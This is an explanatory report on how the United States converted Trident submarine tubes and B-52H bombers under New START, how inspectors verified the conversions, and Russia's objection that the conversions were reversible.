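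Podvig believes, from asking around, that the Navy removed the gas generators from the 56 tubes and bolted the covers shut. The Navy has not published a full description. Podvig's account fits a 2019 article on the military news site TWZ, *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt*, which mentions the removal of components and a steel plate that seals each tube. The article is about a letter of complaint that the Russian government sent to members of Congress in December 2018.

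Without a gas generator, the tube cannot eject a missile, and the bolted-down cover would block the missile even if it could. But the tube is the same width and height as before, so a Trident would still fit.

This conversion is close to elimination under New START, for which crews also removed the hatches and fairings. A submarine that still goes on patrol needs its hatches to keep the sea out, so removing the gas generator is the main part of the elimination procedure that a navy can still carry out.

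A Trident II can carry eight warheads, so missiles in the 56 disabled tubes could have carried 448. In practice, the Navy loaded far fewer on each missile because of the separate limit of 1,550 warheads. Kristensen counted 945 warheads on 212 deployed missiles in September 2017, an average of between four and five each.

The Navy also had spare missiles. U.S. government data for March 2019 list 239 Trident missiles that were not in tubes and 71 empty tubes that still counted. Some of the spares were presumably for test flights, but on paper there were enough to fill both the 71 empty tubes and the 56 disabled ones, with more than a hundred left over. The number of working tubes kept those missiles ashore, and 56 tubes were disabled only by a missing gas generator and a bolted cover.

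### The wiring of the B-52H

Reservists of the 307th Bomb Wing converted the first B-52H at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana in the summer of 2015, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC completes first New START bomber conversion*. The command, which runs the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, finished the rest by early 2017, as planned.

The most detailed public list of what the mechanics did comes from the Russian government. The 2018 letter, which TWZ quotes, describes these steps:

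- They removed the nuclear code enabling switch and the interconnection box.
- They mounted an "inhibitor plate" for the switch.
- They removed the cable connectors that went with this equipment.
- They put caps on the ends of the wire bundles.

American nuclear weapons stay locked until they receive a code. Judging by its name, the switch was part of the equipment the crew used to send that code from the cockpit. A converted B-52H might be able to lift a nuclear cruise missile, but its crew could not make the weapon work. The plate presumably covers the spot where the switch was, so that nobody can fit a new switch without removing the plate.

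Nothing on the list involves the bomb bays or the pylons. The Air Force wanted them left alone because the conversion had to preserve "the full conventional capabilities of the B-52", as Air Force Global Strike Command put it. The converted bombers need intact bays and pylons to carry conventional cruise missiles and other weapons. The omission also suggests that the Air Force used its own procedure rather than one from the menu, which would explain why Chambers talked about presenting the method to the Russians.

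A bomber converted in this way looks much the same as before, but New START required nuclear and non-nuclear bombers of the same type to be distinguishable. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, then head of Global Strike Command, promised a marker visible from outside. "It's basically going to be a box," he said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-52 Denuclearization Set to Begin*. Observers now look instead for the prominent antenna on each side of a nuclear-capable B-52H's rear fuselage, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable*. *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bombers* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2024) is a visual guide to help people in countries that host the bombers tell which kind has landed.

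### Why the figures for the B-52H differ

Some sources count 41 converted B-52Hs, including those in storage, while others count only the 30 in service.

The Air Force originally meant to convert 42 bombers, 30 flying and 12 in storage at Davis-Monthan. Nautilus Institute's *B-52H Fleet Structure and New START Treaty-related Armament Capability Changes, 2008-2024* (2024) tracks what happened to individual aircraft by serial number. An accident in May 2016 destroyed one of the 30, leaving 41 to convert. In 2019, the Air Force took a converted bomber out of storage to replace the lost one. The replacement returned to service in 2021, still conventional-only. The Air Force also took apart a stored bomber that year to use as a model for fitting new equipment.

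| | In service | In storage | Taken apart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in 2015 | 30 | 12 | 0 | 42 |
| End of conversions, March 2017 | 29 | 12 | 0 | 41 |
| From 2021 to 2024 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 41 |

Another 46 B-52Hs kept their nuclear equipment, for an active fleet of 76.

The serial numbers also show that, unlike the old B-52Gs, two stored B-52Hs returned to service in these years. One left Davis-Monthan in February 2015 and was flying as a nuclear-capable bomber 19 months later. The other, which replaced the aircraft lost in 2016, took 22 months. Because the Air Force could restore a stored B-52H in under two years, the stored aircraft were a reserve, though a slow one, and it had good reason to want to keep them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Select B-52s Enter Denuclearization*, the Air Force converted the 12 stored aircraft to spare them from destruction under the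 treaty.

### Why the United States did not scrap whole submarines and bombers

In April 2014, the United States had 454 silos, 336 submarine tubes and 96 bombers, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Plans Balanced Cuts to Nuclear Launchers Under Treaty With Russia* (2014). That made 886 launchers and bombers to fit under a ceiling of 800. (The 96 bombers seem to be the 20 B-2s and 76 B-52Hs then in the fleet, excluding the stored B-52Hs, which needed separate treatment.) The Pentagon reached exactly 800 by converting 56 tubes and 30 bombers, which left 454 silos, 280 tubes and 66 bombers.

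The Air Force kept every silo, including 50 that it emptied but kept "warm", meaning ready to take a missile again. Each warm silo still took a place under the limit of 800 that a submarine tube or bomber could have had. If the Air Force had filled those 50 silos with gravel, the Pentagon would have needed 36 conversions instead of 86. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Sets Numbers for New START* treated the decision to keep them as the main surprise of the plan.

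The Navy met its share by converting four tubes on each of its 14 submarines, which took a sixth of the missiles off each boat but kept every boat on the patrol schedule. It could have scrapped submarines instead, since the 56 tubes were equivalent to two and a third boats. But only about 12 of the 14 were available at any one time, with the others in long overhauls, and scrapping two or three would have left fewer submarines at sea for an enemy to look for. Spreading the cut across the fleet also suited the limit of 240 deployed Tridents that the United States had said it would keep to, because 12 boats with 20 tubes each carry exactly that many.

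The Air Force uses its B-52 bombers heavily for conventional bombing and plans to fly them into the 2050s. Cutting the tail off a working B-52 would have ended its nuclear role, but it would also have thrown away decades of conventional service. Mechanics could remove the nuclear role alone by disconnecting some equipment.

American officials also said openly that they wanted to keep their options. In 2014, they told reporters that the plan offered flexibility and "a bit of a hedge", according to The Moscow Times. The Department of Defense's *Report on Plan to Implement the Nuclear Force Reductions* (2014) has a section on maintaining the flexibility of the nuclear force within the treaty's limits. Such a hedge is legitimate, and the warm silos were an openly declared example. But a hedge has to be something the government can bring back, while an item left the treaty's count because it could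 no longer do its old job. The easier a conversion was to reverse, the more useful it was to the Pentagon as a hedge and the less useful to Russia as a reduction.

The conversions changed the working nuclear force very little. Kristensen found that the number of bombers with nuclear missions in the war plans was about the same in early 2018 as in 2011. The Air Force evidently had more nuclear-equipped B-52Hs than it planned to use for nuclear strikes, and it converted the surplus.

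### Deeper conversions: the Tomahawk submarines and the B-1B

The United States had already converted other equipment more thoroughly. Between 2002 and 2008, the Navy rebuilt its four oldest Ohio-class submarines, the *Ohio*, *Michigan*, *Florida* and *Georgia*, to carry conventional Tomahawk cruise missiles.

This was major shipyard work. The *Ohio* went out of service in October 2002 for conversion at Puget Sound Naval Shipyard, where workers fitted new launching systems into the old Trident tubes. A rebuilt boat can carry up to 154 of the much smaller Tomahawks in 22 tubes, or seven to a tube, according to 19FortyFive, a defense news site. The boats can also carry underwater drones and more than 66 Navy SEALs with their equipment.

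A Trident does not fit in a tube full of Tomahawk launchers, so the rebuilding had roughly the same effect as New START's option of shrinking the tube. Returning one of these submarines to its old role would also mean stripping out the new launchers and losing a conventional warship that the Navy uses, which discourages reconversion. The Navy has no such reason to keep a sealed tube on a Trident submarine closed, because the tube has no other use.

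Converting the four submarines could not lower the Navy's START I count, because the tubes were still in the hulls, and the Navy had not done it for that purpose. The 96 tubes stopped counting only under New START, and only because the Pentagon had insisted on it, as Warner told the Senate.

Acton and Vaddi recommend that a treaty to follow New START have the parties convert submarine tubes by an alternative procedure that the United States had already used elsewhere. They most likely mean the Tomahawk boats. The recommendation is reasonable if a navy converts a whole submarine. It is harder to apply to four tubes on a boat that still carries twenty Tridents, since few navies would want to pay for a new weapon system that uses only a sixth of the boat's tubes.

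The B-1B bomber is the closest comparison for the B-52H because in both cases the Air Force wanted to keep a working conventional bomber, but it went further with the B-1B. Master Sergeant Brian Hudson, who managed the aircraft's electronics for Global Strike Command, described the work in *START Lanced the B-1's Nukes* (2017). Crews modified the external attachment points so that nuclear pylons could never be fitted again. Inside the weapons bays, they cut and removed the wire bundles for arming nuclear weapons. They then destroyed the pylons.

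| | B-1B | B-52H |
|---|---|---|
| Arming wires | Cut and removed | Capped and left in place |
| External attachments | Modified to reject nuclear pylons | No change listed |
| Nuclear pylons | Destroyed | Still in use on the nuclear-capable aircraft |
| Share of the fleet converted | All | 30 of 76 in service |

Officials told the article's reporter that the B-1B would never be a nuclear bomber again. That is a strong claim, since the aircraft's bomb bays are intact and its manufacturer is still in business. But reversing the conversion would require making new wiring and pylons and rebuilding the attachment points, whereas a converted B-52H still has its original wires.

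The difference probably has more to do with the makeup of the two fleets than with American good faith. The Air Force was taking every B-1B out of the nuclear role, so it no longer needed the pylons and could destroy them all. But it was keeping 46 nuclear-capable B-52Hs, so it had to keep stocking switches, boxes and connectors for them and training people to install these parts. The same parts would fit the 30 converted B-52Hs.

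## Confirming the work and fixing the date an item stops counting

Under New START, finishing the physical work was usually not enough to lower the count. The owner also had to report the work and leave the result where the other side could look at it. The date an item stopped counting mattered most to a government near its ceiling, which had to remove existing items from the count before it could add new ones.

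### From the first notice to the database

The two governments kept a database of the missiles, launchers and bombers under New START. They exchanged a complete update every six months and reported individual changes within five days, except for changes in warhead numbers. The messages went through each country's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, an office that handles treaty notices.

Once a year, each side also sent a plan of how many items of each type it meant to convert or eliminate. The notification forms, which the U.S. government has put online, and the treaty's other rules give this sequence for a particular item:

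1. The owner announced that it intended to do the work. It gave the type and number of items, their identifiers, the place and the planned starting date.
2. It reported that the work had begun and named the procedure.
3. Its crews carried out the procedure, at a declared facility or wherever the item stood.
4. It reported that the work was complete and, if the item had to go to a viewing site, gave the coordinates.
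5. It left the item in view of satellites, open to inspection, or both, generally for 30 or 60 days.
6. If inspectors came, they wrote a report of what they had seen, which the team leader and one of the hosts signed.
7. The owner sent notice of the change in the database.

Because each notice named the procedure, the other side's satellite analysts could check whether the work matched it. A silo that crews are filling with gravel, for example, looks different from one they are digging out. Each notice also had a serial number and a space for the numbers of related notices, so analysts could follow a bomber from the announcement to its removal from the database.

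The signed report was only a record. Neither START I nor New START gave inspectors a vote on whether the item should leave the count. START I called for a "factual written report" of the inspectors' observations. Under New START, a team leader who thought the hosts had broken the inspection rules could write a statement into the report, and the hosts could add a reply.

It is less clear what should happen if inspectors examined a converted item and were not convinced. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the official American commentary, says that the owner may put a converted item to other uses after "confirmation of the completion of conversion". This could mean that the other side must agree that the conversion is complete, or only that it must have a chance to inspect the item. The second reading fits better with the rule that the item leaves the count even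 if nobody comes to inspect it. Russia later complained that it could not confirm the results of the American conversions, and the wording gave that complaint some support.

### When the count fell

The two treaties put the date at different points in the work.

| Item | Stopped counting under START I | Stopped counting under New START |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated silo | When crews had removed the door and finished the hole | After an inspection, or after 60 days |
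| Eliminated submarine tube | When crews had removed all the submarine's hatches and fairings | On notice that the work was complete |
| Eliminated bomber | When crews had severed the tail | After 60 days |
| Eliminated mobile launcher | When crews had finished, with inspectors watching | After an inspection, or after 60 days (30 if the owner collected several for one inspection) |
| Converted submarine tube | No such procedure | After an inspection, or after 30 days |
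| Converted bomber | Moved to its new category after an inspection, or after 20 days | After an inspection, or after 30 days |

Under START I, some items stopped counting early in the elimination work. According to the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination*, a bomber stopped counting at the first cut, before crews had started on the wings. A submarine's tubes stopped counting once the hatches and fairings were off, although the tubes were still in place and the yard might not finish cutting up the hull for months.

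The risk in this was limited because a submarine can't safely dive without its hatches, and the owner had to keep it visible to satellites throughout and still had to finish the job. START I was stricter about silos. It counted a silo as still holding a missile until the crews had finished the hole, even if the door was open and the missile was a kilometer away.

New START mostly put the waiting period before the reduction instead of after it. This makes sense because the work had become much lighter. When the whole procedure is one saw cut, no heavier destruction follows, and the other side has more reason to want to see the item before the total drops.

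Eliminated submarine tubes were the exception, because they stopped counting as soon as the owner reported that the work was complete. The submarine then had to stay in view of satellites for 60 days. The commentary describes completion and notice as "sufficient" but gives no reason. Inspectors had no access to the yards where this work took place, so there was no point in waiting for an inspection. That does not explain why the negotiators did not require the 60 days of satellite viewing to end before the tubes stopped counting.

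If nobody inspected the item during the period, it left the count anyway when the period ended. This protected the owner, since a government could not delay its rival's reductions by declining to send inspectors. It also saved effort, because neither side wanted to send a team to every site. A government that let the period pass missed its chance to see the finished work up close before the count changed, though it might get another chance later.

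START I had a different procedure for mobile missiles and launchers. Crews could not begin destroying them until inspectors had arrived and identified them, and the inspectors then watched the destruction. The protocol sets no period after which the owner could go ahead alone. For a weapon lost in an accident, by contrast, START I relied on the owner's judgment that it was gone and on the date the owner gave, even if that date was a guess.

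### A silo and a submarine tube, day by day

Suppose a crew opens a silo's door on 1 March to start eliminating it, and has dug it out to eight meters by 30 April. The owner reports completion that day.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins | 1 March | 1 March |
| Work complete | 30 April (deadline 28 August) | 30 April |
| Last day to inspect | Satellite monitoring only | 30 May |
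| Silo stops counting | 30 April | On the day an inspection ends, otherwise 29 June |
| Owner may cover the hole | After 29 July | After an inspection, otherwise after 29 June |

Under START I, the total falls immediately, but the silo hole has to stay open for another 90 days. Under New START, the owner may have to wait 60 days for the total to fall, but gets the site back a month sooner. If inspectors arrive on 10 May and finish that day, the silo stops counting then and the owner can level the ground.

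Suppose a navy begins converting four tubes on a submarine on 1 March. It completes the work on 20 March, with the submarine at its base, and sends notice that day. The submarine must be available for inspection there for 30 days. If inspectors finish their visit on 2 April, the four tubes stop counting that day. If no inspectors come, the tubes stop counting on 19 April. If the navy had eliminated the tubes instead, they would have stopped counting on 20 March, when it sent the notice, but the submarine could not have gone back to sea.

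The delay would have mattered close to the treaty's deadline of 5 February 2018. Without an inspection, tubes had to be ready by 6 January to leave the count in time. The US Navy avoided the problem by finishing in 2017.

A month's wait is a burden for a submarine on a patrol schedule. The wait was slightly more restrictive for a converted bomber, which its owner could not fly at all until it was inspected or the 30 days ended.

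### Identifying the item and recognizing the conversion

New START used identifiers so that inspectors could tell which converted bomber they were looking at, and exhibitions to show them how it was supposed to differ from one equipped for nuclear weapons.

A unique identifier is a permanent mark on each missile and heavy bomber. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the owner chose the mark's size, applied it with its own technology and could not change the mark afterwards. For a missile, the mark went on the first stage, with a copy on the canister or container. Notices of conversion and elimination listed the identifiers, and inspectors could read them on the items.

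The owner made the marks, so in principle it could have put the same one on two missiles. Inspectors visiting a base could read the identifier of every undeployed missile there, so the owner would have had to keep them from finding both, which made cheating harder but not impossible.

Silos don't need an identifier because they don't move. Inspectors used a satellite receiver to check a silo's coordinates against the declared ones. A submarine tube had no permanent mark either. It carried a copy of the identifier of the missile inside it, so a converted tube with no missile would presumably be identified only by the submarine's name and the tube's position.

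The owner exhibited the first converted item of each type to show what the conversion looked like. The hosts described the item's distinguishing features, which inspectors could use to tell it from an unconverted one, and provided a photograph of each feature. Inspectors compared the photographs with the item and could ask for a better picture if one was unsatisfactory. The hosts also showed an unconverted item where that was useful. Inspectors could measure the features at points the hosts chose. The photographs then went into the signed report.

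Later inspectors used that report as their guide. If the first converted tube had a particular cover in a particular place, they looked for the same cover on the next one.

This saved a great deal of argument on site, but the owner chose the features. A feature could reliably identify a converted bomber without having anything to do with why the bomber could no longer use nuclear weapons. For example, the Air Force planned to put an external box on its converted B-52Hs. An observer could use the box to tell which kind of B-52H had landed, but not to check that the cockpit switch was still missing. The box would not affect the bomber's ability to use nuclear weapons, so someone could restore that ability and leave the box in place.

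The treaty's definition of "distinguishable" allowed for this. Two versions of a bomber had to differ in their functional and external features taken together, and the differences had to be visible by satellite or during an inspection.

### What inspectors could do on site

New START had two kinds of inspection. Type One inspections took place at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, mainly to check how many warheads those missiles or bombers carried. Type Two inspections took place at storage depots, repair plants, test ranges and former bases, and inspectors also used them to confirm that the owner had converted or eliminated an item as reported.

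At a filled silo, the inspectors' task was simple. They confirmed the coordinates and looked at the gravel. At a converted submarine tube they could do more:

- They could watch the tube continuously while the hosts prepared it for viewing.
- They could look inside and take measurements.
- They could check that the components needed to launch a missile were missing.
- They could compare the tube with the features recorded at the exhibition.

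Measuring a launch tube is useful if a navy has made it too small for a missile. The American tubes kept their original dimensions, so the useful check was whether the gas generator was missing.

For a converted bomber, the annex let inspectors read the identifier, view the aircraft and confirm the recorded features. It did not mention measurements at this stage. The viewing was meant to confirm that the owner had followed the treaty's procedure, but for a B-52H that meant looking at capped wires and a plate over the place where a switch had been.

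The hosts controlled much of what the inspectors saw. Escorts often chose the spot from which inspectors viewed an item. Inspectors could not use cameras and had to ask the escort to take a photograph. They also could not enter a shipyard to see a submarine's tubes during conversion. According to the commentary, the owner could not adequately protect its secrets during inspections there, and satellites can generally monitor submarines. Both governments accepted this, as they had under START I.

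Satellite images are a poor substitute here because they can show a submarine in a yard and perhaps an open hatch, but not a gas generator deep inside the tube. Russian inspectors therefore had to judge each conversion from the finished tube, after the submarine had returned to its base.

The annex also has no procedure for testing whether a converted item would work. Inspectors could not connect a power supply to a bomber's capped wires or ask a mechanic to show how long fitting a new switch would take. They could use radiation detectors, which measured neutrons, to confirm that an object on a missile or bomber was not a nuclear weapon, but not to determine whether an empty bomber could use one.

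All this suited a treaty whose test was whether the owner had carried out a procedure. It was less suited to finding out how hard the work would be to reverse, which depended as much on the spare parts in the owner's warehouses and the skills of its mechanics as on the condition of the tube or the aircraft.

### Checking that a conversion lasted

A converted tube might be altered during a single shipyard stay, so a visit within 30 days of the conversion could not confirm the tube's status for the life of the treaty.

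New START allowed later checks. During a Type One inspection of a submarine base, inspectors could pick a converted tube and confirm that it "remains incapable of launching an SLBM". Up to five of them could look inside and compare the tube with the exhibition record. They could also examine anything the hosts removed to prepare the tube for viewing, to check that it was not part of a missile and had not been used to make the tube work again.

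Inspectors had a similar right on the four Tomahawk submarines. The annex explicitly refers to confirming that nobody has "reconverted" the launcher on these submarines, and inspectors checked whether the critical components were still absent.

By design, the inspection rules gave the host very little time to undo a secret refit of a tube before inspectors arrived. Inspectors named the site only after landing in the country, within four hours. One hour after the deadline for naming it, the host had to freeze activity there. On a Type One inspection of a submarine base, the host could not open the hatches of converted tubes or move submarines into drydock. On a Type Two inspection, it could not install or remove equipment in such tubes.

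The rules for bombers were less complete. At a former nuclear base with converted bombers, inspectors could read the tail numbers of the aircraft they had selected, confirm the recorded features, and check that the bombers still could not use nuclear weapons. The host could not move any of the converted bombers or change their equipment in the meantime. These rules suited the B-1B, because the whole type left the nuclear role. The annex sets out no equivalent procedure for converted bombers at a base that still had nuclear ones. Its Type One procedures for aircraft cover "deployed" heavy bombers, and the treaty used that word only for nuclear-equipped aircraft.

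Finding a reconverted item on one of these later visits would not have automatically put it back in the count. An inspector who found a new gas generator in a converted tube could report it, and the two governments would then have had to deal with it through the Bilateral Consultative Commission or ordinary diplomacy.

### Nine years of inspections, then none

Under New START, each side could carry out ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections a year. The Congressional Research Service describes the treaty's monitoring as less costly and complex than START I's, and the small number of inspections is part of the reason.

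The eight Type Two inspections allowed each year had to cover silos, bombers and storage depots as well as submarines. The US Navy converted tubes on all 14 of its Trident submarines within about a year. Confirming each one on a separate Type Two visit would have used nearly two years' worth of Russia's inspections, with almost none left for anything else. Two converted submarines at the same base might have shared a visit, and Russia could also look at converted tubes during Type One inspections. For eliminated mobile launchers and missile motor cases, the treaty let the owner collect items in one place so that one inspection could cover them all.

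The two countries carried out 328 inspections in all. Their combined quota was 36 a year, or 324 over the nine treaty years from February 2011 to February 2020, so both governments probably used nearly every visit they were allowed and made a few more in early 2020.

The United States and Russia halted inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022, as the United States tried to restart them, Russia announced that it was temporarily withdrawing its facilities from inspection. It said that Western sanctions and travel restrictions made it harder for Russian inspectors to reach the United States than for American inspectors to reach Russia. That November, Russia called off a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two sides would have discussed the problem.

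After Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, the United States withheld its own six-monthly data that spring and stopped sending most treaty notices on 1 June. From then on, neither side would learn through the treaty that the other had converted an item or changed one back.

When the Senate approved New START, it required the president to submit a yearly report covering, among other things, Russian compliance and any conversion and elimination procedures the parties had adopted. The State Department (2025) still cites this requirement in its report on 2024, when no inspections took place.

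Each government still had its satellites and its files from earlier years, which included photographs of distinguishing features. These were very useful for monitoring eliminated weapons, because if either government had seen the other reopening an eliminated silo, it would have had clear grounds for suspicion.

Converted weapons were harder to follow, and the disputed ones were American. Russia could still look for the antennas that mark a nuclear-capable B-52H, and independent researchers tracked individual aircraft by serial number. But mechanics could reconnect the wiring inside a hangar before anyone changed the outside of the aircraft.

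A converted submarine tube was even harder to identify. From above, its closed hatch presumably looks much like the hatch of a working tube next to it. Russian inspectors had their last chance to look inside one in March 2020, almost six years before the treaty expired.

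## Must a conversion be irreversible? Russia's objection and the US reply

Russian inspectors saw one of the sealed Trident tubes and one of the rewired B-52Hs, but Russia still refused to accept that these conversions took weapons out of the count. It argued that American crews could put the missing parts back. The United States replied that New START never required a conversion to be permanent. The two governments had not settled the question when the treaty expired.

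### Complaints before 2018

Russia first complained in public in February 2018, after complaining in private for some time. The worry behind the complaints goes back to the 1990s.

Late in that decade, a Russian research group, the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, raised the case of the B-1B bomber in *Nuclear Arms Reduction*. The United States had given 93 B-1Bs a conventional mission without removing their attachment joints or the equipment for guiding nuclear weapons. The bombers still counted under START I, so the United States had not yet gained anything from the change. Looking ahead to later treaties, the center estimated that returning them to a nuclear role could add more than 2,000 weapons. It suggested that Washington declare, as a gesture of goodwill, that the conversion was irreversible.

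Russian officials also cared particularly about New START's limit of 800 launchers and bombers. *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (Semenov, 2021) describes the inclusion of that limit as one of the Russian delegation's major achievements in the talks. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had let the United States make its reductions by removing warheads from missiles and keeping the launchers, which could be reloaded later. Russia therefore had good reason to look closely at any launcher that no longer counted toward the limit but still worked.

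American senators had the same worry about Russia. They required a yearly report on New START certifying that no conversion or elimination procedure had created ambiguities that could defeat the treaty's purpose. Otherwise, as the State Department describes it, the report had to list any procedures that Russia had demonstrated but that were still ambiguous or did not achieve the treaty's goals. The senators evidently thought a government might watch a demonstration and remain unconvinced.

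By the end of 2015, the United States had shown Russian inspectors the first converted B-52H and let them examine the converted tubes on a submarine, the USS *West Virginia*. Russia raised its concerns through the treaty's private channels, and the United States gave a demonstration in response.

The arms-control analyst Pavel Podvig later learned that in 2017 the two governments had considered a joint statement in which they would outline their differences over the conversions and agree to disagree. "But something didn't work out," Podvig wrote, though he couldn't say what. The statement might have let Russia record its objection without accusing the United States of a violation, and let the United States keep its conversions. After the idea failed, Russia made its objection public.

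### From a reservation to an accusation

On 5 February 2018, the deadline for meeting New START's limits, the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that Russia had met them. According to TASS, the ministry took note of a similar US announcement, but said the United States had met the limits only partly through real reductions, and otherwise by converting launchers and B-52Hs in a way that Russia could not verify.

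The State Department replied that its conversion procedures were "in full compliance with its Treaty obligations" and promised to keep discussing technical questions in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, according to VOA's *Russia Says It Met Nuclear Limits, Questions US Compliance* (2018).

Three weeks later the Foreign Ministry specified that it objected to the exclusion of 56 Trident launchers, 41 B-52Hs and four silos used for training, according to TASS's *Russia urges US to ensure that contested points on New START Treaty* (2018). The ministry still said it expected a "constructive search" for solutions.

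The ministry's tone hardened over the year. The commission met in Geneva in April, and neither government published anything about the outcome. A few days after the meeting, the ministry accused the United States of "incorrect manipulations", TASS reported. That spring Vladimir Ermakov, the ministry's director for arms control, said the two sides could discuss extending the treaty only once the United States had fully returned to compliance. By October the ministry was saying that the United States "still exceeds by 101" the limit of 800, according to TASS (2018).

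The United States had certified that Russia was complying with New START, though it had questions of its own. Topychkanov, Kile and Davis report in *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament* that Russia wanted all its issues resolved before any extension. The treaty was due to expire in February 2021, so the complaint gave Russia some leverage.

In December 2018 Russian officials made their case to members of Congress in an unsigned letter, which the Wall Street Journal reported the following month. It is unusual to write to a foreign legislature about a treaty dispute, and the officials presumably hoped that lawmakers would press the Trump administration, which was openly skeptical of arms control.

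They also used the letter to play down American concerns about Russia's new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. According to TWZ, they argued that these weapons had far less to do with the treaty than the converted bombers and tubes did. So whatever its merits, the complaint about the conversions was useful to Russia in bargaining.

### How Russia got to 901

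The United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers in February 2018. Russia's total comes from adding back everything it thought the United States had wrongly left out:

| | US declaration | Disputed items | Russia's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | 454 | 4 | 458 |
| Submarine tubes | 280 | 56 | 336 |
| Bombers | 66 | 41 | 107 |
| Total | 800 | 101 | 901 |

The arithmetic is right if all the disputed items count. The United States had planned its forces to match the ceiling exactly, so counting even one disputed tube would have put it over.

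Even by Russia's count, the United States broke only one of the three ceilings. It had 652 deployed missiles and bombers (Fedasiuk 2018, *U.S., Russia Meet New START Limits*). The disputed tubes and silos held no missiles, so they would not have counted as deployed. Adding all 41 disputed bombers gives 693, still under the limit of 700. Counting one warhead per bomber would have raised the warhead total from 1,350 to 1,391, under the limit of 1,550.

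The recount therefore concerns reserve capacity. Russia was accusing the United States of keeping too many places where it could put weapons later.

### The four training silos

The four training silos are the smallest part of the dispute, and Russia's case looks weakest there. The US Air Force uses them to teach crews and maintenance workers at its three missile bases. New START counts a "silo training launcher", which it defines as a full-scale silo launcher set aside for training. The United States maintains that its silos do not count because they are replicas that cannot launch a missile, and so are not full-scale launchers.

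Russia called this an arbitrary renaming. Russia's suspicion had some basis, because the United States had reported the same silos as training launchers under START I. Counting them might also have caused a second problem, because New START allowed only one silo training launcher at each base for each type of missile stationed there, and F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming has two of the four.

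Podvig largely sided with the United States on this point, since "full-scale" does suggest an ability to launch, but he thought the United States should explain why it had stopped counting the silos. He noted that F.E. Warren had once offered the public a tour of its training silo, so the Air Force could surely have arranged one for Russian inspectors. The visit would not have had to count as one of Russia's yearly inspections.

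### What the treaty's text supports

Russia's argument about the tubes and bombers begins with a clause in New START's protocol that requires the owner to carry out a conversion so that the other party "can confirm the results". Russia argued that if a navy can refit a tube, inspectors cannot confirm that it is incapable of launching a missile. Russia therefore considered such a tube an empty launcher, which counts toward the limit of 800.

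The United States answered that the treaty does not say a conversion must be irreversible, and that Russia could use its inspections to check that the tubes and bombers stayed converted. The protocol also supports the US position, because it lists removing critical components, such as the gas generator, as one of the options.

For the submarine tubes, the text mostly favors the United States. A navy can put back almost any component it can take out. If that were enough to disqualify a conversion, the negotiators would have had no reason to include removing components as an option.

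The inspection rules also suggest that conversions did not have to be permanent, since they provided for later checks that nobody had refitted a converted tube. The two countries could have required something close to permanence, as they had in START II's rules for silos.

Russia can still rely on the clause about confirming results, which applies to every conversion, including those that use a listed method. But the protocol does not define "results". The term could mean that the tube has no gas generator, which inspectors can confirm by looking inside. It could also mean that the navy could not use the tube in a future crisis, which no inspection of the tube alone could confirm.

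The first reading fits better with the rest of the inspection rules, and the second with the purpose of the 800 limit.

The American case is weaker for the B-52H. If the Air Force did devise its own procedure, the United States could not cite a method Russia had agreed to in advance. It had to rely on the general requirement that the bomber be incapable of "employing" nuclear weapons.

Checking the bombers was also harder. In their letter to Congress, the Russian officials complained that their inspectors had seen one converted B-52H but had no good way to verify that the other 40 had been converted the same way. The gap in the inspection rules for bases with both kinds of bomber partly supports their complaint.

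The argument from inspections also held only while inspections continued. An inspector can discover that a navy has refitted a tube but cannot prevent the refit, and the right to inspect ended with the treaty. Inspections had already stopped in March 2020.

### Podvig's second thoughts

Podvig's view of the dispute shifted as more information came out. When Russia first made its objection public, he noted that the treaty gave owners a lot of freedom in how they designed conversions, and he found no sign that Russia had declared itself unsatisfied after the demonstration.

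By April 2018, after asking around, Podvig thought that Russia "probably has a point". He thought a right to confirm the results implied that Russia had to agree that the procedure worked. He also thought it would be more accurate to call the tubes non-deployed launchers and count them, since the Navy could still use them for missiles. He understood that the United States did not dispute that the conversions were reversible.

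After learning of the protocol's list of options, Podvig conceded in an update that Russia's point might not be as strong as it had seemed, "but there is still a point there."

Podvig was less concerned about the bombers, arguing that no bomber conversion is ever irreversible, that both sides understood this risk, and that they arguably had other ways to tell whether a bomber had a nuclear mission. That view is sensible in practice, although the treaty's text supports the United States more strongly on the tubes than on the bombers.

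Podvig also recalled that Russia had complained about the cost of conversion and elimination under START I. He understood this to be one reason New START did not prescribe more specific procedures. If so, Russia helped create the flexibility it later objected to.

Acton and Vaddi conclude that the United States chose its method for the tubes in good faith, but would probably have raised the same objections if Russia had used the same method. The condition the Senate attached in 2010 suggests they are right.

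### Ryabkov's 1,286 warheads

On 7 February 2019 Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said the converted tubes and bombers could carry 1,286 nuclear warheads "in the worst-case scenario", according to MPR News. Added to the 1,550 the treaty allowed, that would make 2,836, nearly double the limit. Ryabkov also warned that there was almost no time left to resolve this and other issues before the treaty expired.

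The news report does not explain the figure, but one can come close to it by assuming a full load for every missile and bomber:

- 56 tubes × 8 warheads = 448
- 41 bombers × 20 weapons = 820
- Total = 1,268

This is 18 short of Ryabkov's figure of 1,286. The two numbers differ only in the order of their last two digits, so somebody may have swapped them by mistake. No realistic loading gives exactly 1,286. If every missile carries the same number of warheads, and every bomber carries the same number as every other bomber, the total is 1,286 only with one warhead on each missile and 30 on each bomber.

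The figure is a worst-case upper bound on capacity. It would be reached only if the United States had enough spare missiles, cruise missiles and warheads to fill every place. It also includes the 12 bombers then in storage in the Arizona desert. Without those bombers, the total falls to 1,028.

Comparing the figure with the 1,550 limit is also misleading, because the figure includes full bomber loads and the limit does not. Under the treaty's rules, the disputed items would have added 489 warheads, 448 on missiles and 41 for the bombers. Counting full bomber loads would also have raised both countries' totals for the bombers they had already declared.

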